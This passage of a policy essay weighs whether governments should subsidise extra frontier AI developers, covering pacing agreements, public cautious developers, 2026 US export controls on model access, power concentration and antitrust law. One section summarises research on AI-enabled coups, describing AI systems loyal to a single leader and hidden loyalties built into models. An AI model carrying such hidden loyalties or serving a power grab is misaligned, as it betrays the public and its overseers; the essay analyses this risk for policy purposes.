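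A merged developer would also be stronger than those it replaced. In the earlier example of a pacing agreement at half speed, an outsider that halved its gap and moved at full speed caught up in 12 months instead of 40. If merging four weak outsiders had the same effect, it would leave the agreement less time than if they had stayed separate.

If the merged developer joins a coordination agreement, its strength may help sustain it. In the cartel formulas, a member with a small share is the most tempted to cheat, so an equal partner is more reliable than a struggling one. Pooling is therefore safest for coordination if the partners commit to joining before they create the developer.

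In Tan and colleagues' plan, national bodies would adapt the shared model and run it in their own countries, much as national airlines fly Airbus jets. A single party could then be responsible for keeping to a limit on training, but each national body would have to follow rules on safeguards and release. The company would start by building demand for existing open models, so the plan wouldn't add a frontier developer at first.

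Belfield's version would reduce the number of parties further, because it would combine the leading developers. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together, absorb the remaining projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. But the leading American companies would have to give up their independence, which makes this much harder to achieve than a merger of followers.

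### A public developer that puts safety first

A government could instead run a developer designed to be cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding such a developer can improve welfare in some environments, though in their model more firms usually make the race riskier. According to UChicago Harris, the public project might reach advanced AI more safely itself, and private developers might become more cautious in response. The researchers find that a private firm's believable commitment to go slowly has a similar effect on its rivals, who then have less reason to hurry.

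An example shows why the response of private developers matters most. Suppose three private developers are equally likely to win the race, and the winner has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A public developer then enters with a 10% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

| Private developers' response | Their risk if they win | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No public entrant | 30% | 30% |
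| Entry changes nothing | 30% | 27.5% |
| They become more careful | 25% | 23% |
| They race harder | 33% | 30.2% |

The public developer's caution reduces the total risk by only 2.5 percentage points, because a careful developer is unlikely to win. If the other developers race slightly harder, that benefit is cancelled. This example assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If every developer can, the public developer also adds some danger of its own.

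The logic of the race model suggests that public entry is most likely to help if rivals believe the public developer will stay cautious, even after an election or when it falls behind. It also helps if the project doesn't take chips and researchers away from private developers' safety work, and if the industry is small enough that one more entrant doesn't set off a more dangerous race. The public developer should also be much more cautious than its rivals, since subsidising an only slightly more careful developer can backfire in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

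UChicago Harris says Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. It shows that public institutions can train a general-purpose model and publish how they did it. A month earlier, Tan and colleagues judged that Switzerland's national AI effort was not competitive with frontier laboratories but had some use in the public sector. Apertus therefore can't show whether a public developer would stay careful while competing for the lead, or whether private developers would slow down in response.

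### Guaranteed access to other countries' models

A government that mainly wants to use frontier AI may not need its own developer. If the leaders could guarantee it access to their models, it would have less reason to pay for a competitor, and the number of parties to an agreement wouldn't rise. Abecassis and colleagues say buying access to closed models is cheap at first but vulnerable to restrictions. In November 2025 they warned that a leading state could threaten to cut off its customers.

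Seven months later, the United States did so. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

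The law firm Mayer Brown calls the extension of export controls unprecedented. The department had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. A business that could use an older model in the meantime might tolerate such an interruption, but a defence ministry that lost its best tool for finding software flaws during a cyberattack would not. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

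Uncertainty continued after the models returned. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of hacking. Two people told CNBC that the administration was also choosing which companies got new frontier models, although a White House official denied that it approved private releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. In October the government had still not published its framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

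These events made a company's promise of access much less credible, because the company's government can override it. A treaty between governments would be stronger, but a government that feared an attack might break the treaty too. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that the United States will offer broad access to models below the frontier and selective access to the best ones. If so, guaranteed access could replace subsidies meant for ordinary business use more easily than those meant for defence.

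Stafford and Trager's argument about cash also applies to access. A country that only uses a leader's model through the leader's servers doesn't learn how to build one, so its threat to develop its own gets weaker each year. The leader then has less reason to keep its promise. Copies of the model in the customer's own data centres would be harder to cut off but easier to steal.

A modest subsidy could make guaranteed access more dependable. A country with a competent mid-tier developer has a fallback if it loses a foreign service, and can bargain for better terms. The developer would only need to be good enough to keep hospitals, companies and ministries running, which is a much lower standard than reaching the frontier.

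## The case against keeping the number of developers small

A government may have reasons beyond wanting a fallback to subsidise another developer near the frontier. It can accept that the extra developer would make a pacing agreement harder to reach and still fund it, because having very few developers is also dangerous.

### Rivals as a check on power

The argument for a subsidy starts from the danger that someone will use advanced AI to seize or keep power.

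1. Whoever controls the most capable AI could gain power that nobody else can resist, for instance by hacking opponents' systems or replacing soldiers who might refuse an order.
2. This is more likely when very few companies or states have such AI.
3. A subsidised developer would be capable and independent enough to stand in the way.
4. The danger it removes is greater than the danger it adds by making restraint harder.

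Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, defended much of this reasoning in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where they argued tentatively against a single project. They thought that merging the competing American projects into one would make it considerably more likely that a small group seizes power, since no other Western organisation would have comparable AI. They were unsure whether a merger would reduce racing overall, because it would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China.

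*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and others, 2025) describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A coup normally needs many people's cooperation, but AI systems loyal to one leader could do their work instead. Developers could also build hidden loyalties into their models, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. A rival developer helps most against exclusive access, because another group then has similar capabilities. It might also help expose hidden loyalties if its models are good enough to inspect a leading developer's models.

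Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an unregulated AI oligopoly harms politics and national security as well as the economy. They expect rules made in advance to work better than later antitrust cases, so their argument supports regulating the leaders at least as much as funding competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, disputes the premise of an oligopoly, because it sees plenty of entry and rivalry in AI and little sign of lasting market power.

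Political power can remain concentrated even in a competitive market. Five American companies may compete hard for customers, but they are all subject to the US government, which showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Adding a European developer might help check that government's power, whereas adding a sixth American one would do little.

An extra developer is also one more organisation that someone could misuse. Suppose whoever controls each developer has an independent 2% chance of trying to seize power. The chance of at least one attempt is 5.9% with three developers and 7.8% with four. The fourth therefore lowers the overall risk only if it makes attempts about a quarter less likely to succeed. A national champion under an ambitious government might not reduce their chance of success that much.

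The further a developer is behind the leaders, the less it can restrain them. A developer ten months behind could still help defend computer networks and supply hospitals and newspapers with a model that the leaders don't control, but it couldn't stop a leader that exploited a sudden advance within weeks. Closing the gap would make it better able to restrain the leaders, but it would also make it a closer rival, and in several of the race models closer rivals make leaders less careful.

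A government could decide that the check is worth having and rely on safety standards instead of pacing. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that in a world where "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. Many developers could follow the same rules on testing and security, much as chip makers from six regions took part in the emissions agreement.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

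Critics of the leading companies doubt that restraint is their real aim. Companies that agree to slow down can spend less on the race and worry less about a rival's next model. If they also help write the rules, they can choose ones that newcomers can't afford to follow. On this view, a subsidised outsider is useful because it limits the leading companies' rents, meaning profits above the competitive level.

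Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for the warning that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents. Both were criticising more than pacing. On his website, Doctorow describes the AI bubble as one of a series of "pump-and-dump swindles created by monopolists" who need to convince investors. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts his argument that talk of catastrophe suits AI companies because it makes ever more capable AI seem inevitable, so customers spend money on models instead of staff. The post objects that this doesn't show the danger is invented. That seems right, since the break-in at Hugging Face was a real incident and a company can profit from a true warning.

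In the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss efforts to restrict open-weight models and what would happen if a handful of laboratories came to dominate AI. Horowitz, who was defending open models two months before Amodei called for pacing, considers them critical for security, innovation and competition. He has money at stake on both sides, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led Mistral's December 2023 funding round and has invested in OpenAI.

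Other critics responded to Amodei directly. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere but thinks the extra time would also help the leading laboratories strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but doesn't trust the industry to police itself.

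Amodei replies that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, even when this drew accusations of regulatory capture. He has also committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, whether or not its rivals do the same. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it does not reduce Anthropic's lead. He writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies are unlikely to agree to slow down unless they can keep that advantage, but the critics object to their keeping it.

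Customers might gain something from a slowdown. In Gan's model, a developer that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing can raise the share that serves customers from 45% to 70%. Customers could then use today's models more but would wait longer for better ones. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, so it leaves out the interests of customers, who might want a faster pace, and of a catastrophe's other victims, who would want a slower one.

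Agreeing to slow down is a poor way to keep out competitors, because developers outside the agreement catch up while its members wait. Compliance costs protect incumbents better. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. Exempting developers well behind the frontier would remove that burden. But the exemption would have to end before a subsidised follower caught up, or the follower would limit how long the leaders could slow down.

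### Competition as a reason to invest in safety

Competition can make AI products safer when customers or regulators punish accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that provides a language model and at least two competing firms that use it. The firms might be travel agencies that lose money if their chatbots give bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider can train the model to be safer for all of them, and each agency can train its own version further.

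An agency's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*ᵝ

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the part of the cost that comes from imperfect training.

With two agencies, the first one's output is

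*q*₁ = (2 − γ − 2*c*₁ + γ*c*₂)/(4 − γ²)

and its profit before safety spending is proportional to *q*₁². The closer γ is to 1, the more alike the two services are. Suppose γ is 0.5, both agencies have costs of 0.5, and each earns a profit of 4. If extra training cuts the first agency's cost to 0.4, its profit rises to 6.4 and its rival's falls to 3.5. The agency would pay up to 2.4 for the training, although it adds only 1.9 to their combined profit. Competition thus leads the agencies to spend more on safety than they would if they were maximising their joint profit.

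The provider, by contrast, may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit when they bargain over its fee. Tsoy also finds that minimum safety rules raise investment, though very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market.

This result supports competition among the firms that use AI more than competition among frontier developers. Tsoy's main model includes only one AI provider, so it can't show what subsidising a second would do. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and leaves out catastrophes. A government persuaded by this result could subsidise companies that adapt AI models for customers, which would not add any parties to a pacing agreement.

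### What competition law allows

Companies that agreed to slow down might also be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide markets, and they weigh the benefits and harms of most others.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation that range from joint testing and incident reports to a pause when models cross a danger threshold. Joint testing poses an antitrust risk mainly if companies exchange commercial secrets. A pause looks much more like a limit on output, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent one.

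A safety motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society and rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to limit competition would need a narrower defence than the claim that racing is unsafe.

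EU law bans similar agreements, except those that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only the restrictions they need and leave enough competition. Felstead quotes an EU regulation on joint research that expects consumers to benefit from the "increased volume and effectiveness of research and development". A pacing agreement would fit that reasoning badly, because its purpose is to slow research.

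The European Commission has already punished one agreement that held back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The carmakers' agreement limited how clean their cars would be, whereas the chip makers' agreement set a minimum cut in emissions, so a common minimum for AI testing should be easier to defend than a limit on capability. Judging a pacing agreement would be awkward for the Commission, since it has also put money into the fund that backs Mistral.

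Just over a week after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown, which the plaintiffs said could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove more than chief executives' public support for the same idea, which isn't necessarily an agreement, but even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about safety talks.

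AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

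Felstead suggests narrower changes. Congress could build on existing laws that protect information sharing and joint research, and the antitrust agencies could publish guidance to replace the general guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in 2024. A Lawfare article makes similar suggestions, including a law modelled on the exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

These precedents would help more with testing and incident reports than with pacing. The 1984 joint research law reduces the damages that registered ventures can face, but it doesn't protect most agreements that restrict members' separate research. A pacing agreement would probably need a new law, and opinion is still divided on whether it deserves one. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust*, asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation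 or needs special protection.

The White House Accord carries less legal risk than a pacing agreement because it covers controls and audits, not speed. But its signatories plan to meet regularly, and a conversation about audits could easily turn to release dates. President Trump's signature wouldn't protect them from antitrust law if that happened. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme gave its members no immunity.

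If governments set the pace by law, companies need no exemption, and the same law can cover later entrants. The negotiation is then between governments, some of which have no developer of their own.

### Whether a stake brings countries in

A country without a developer may see a pacing agreement as an order from richer countries to wait. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body counted 118 countries that were party to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. If a subsidised developer gave such a country a place in the talks and something to gain from them, the country might accept rules it would otherwise refuse. An agreement could then take longer to negotiate but cover more countries.

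Past negotiations only partly support this argument. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on ozone until its members agreed in 1990 to help pay developing countries' costs. Both had been unwilling to accept rules made largely by others, but they were persuaded by the money rather than by having a new industry. In aviation, most countries accept international safety standards, although very few make airliners. The World Semiconductor Council fits the argument better, because China joined once its chip industry had grown, but the council's next emissions target was weaker.

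Having a stake in AI has not reliably led governments to agree. Frazier reports that France devoted much of the Paris summit of February 2025 to promoting Mistral and attracting capital, whereas the earlier British and South Korean summits had emphasised safety and shared rules. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the Paris declaration. The real test would be whether a government accepts a pacing agreement that binds its own subsidised developer, but none has yet faced that decision.

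A country can also have a stake without training models. The Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has its memory-chip makers, so any agreement that relies on controlling chips needs both countries' help. Frazier proposes another route, giving countries better access to AI technology in return for transparency and inspections. That would give them a reason to consent without adding a developer, provided they trusted the supplier not to cut them off.

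Some would say that everyone exposed to a danger deserves a say in how to limit it, even if this weakens the agreement. Subsidising developers is an odd way to achieve that, because it gives a say only to governments that can afford a developer.

### Weighing catastrophe against concentrated power

Many of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence could narrow them.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
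|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Incidents, and outside tests of unreleased models |
| Can a follower check a leader? | How quickly a follower can match or defend against a leader's new capabilities |
| Would pacing protect incumbents? | Prices, profits and entry after the leaders slow down |
| Does a stake make governments more willing to accept limits? | Talks about limits that would bind their own developers |

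People who agreed on the subsidy's effects could still disagree about whether to support it. Suppose it would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and lower the chance of a lasting dictatorship by three. Someone should then oppose the subsidy if they think the catastrophe would be more than three times as bad as the dictatorship, and otherwise support it. No experiment can settle that comparison, which depends partly on whether people could recover from either outcome. Past dictatorships have ended, but one that didn't need human soldiers or officials might not.

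The choice is only this difficult if the subsidy reduces one danger and increases the other. Subsidising a secretive national champion under an ambitious government could increase both, and the subsidy would then be unjustified however the two dangers were weighed.
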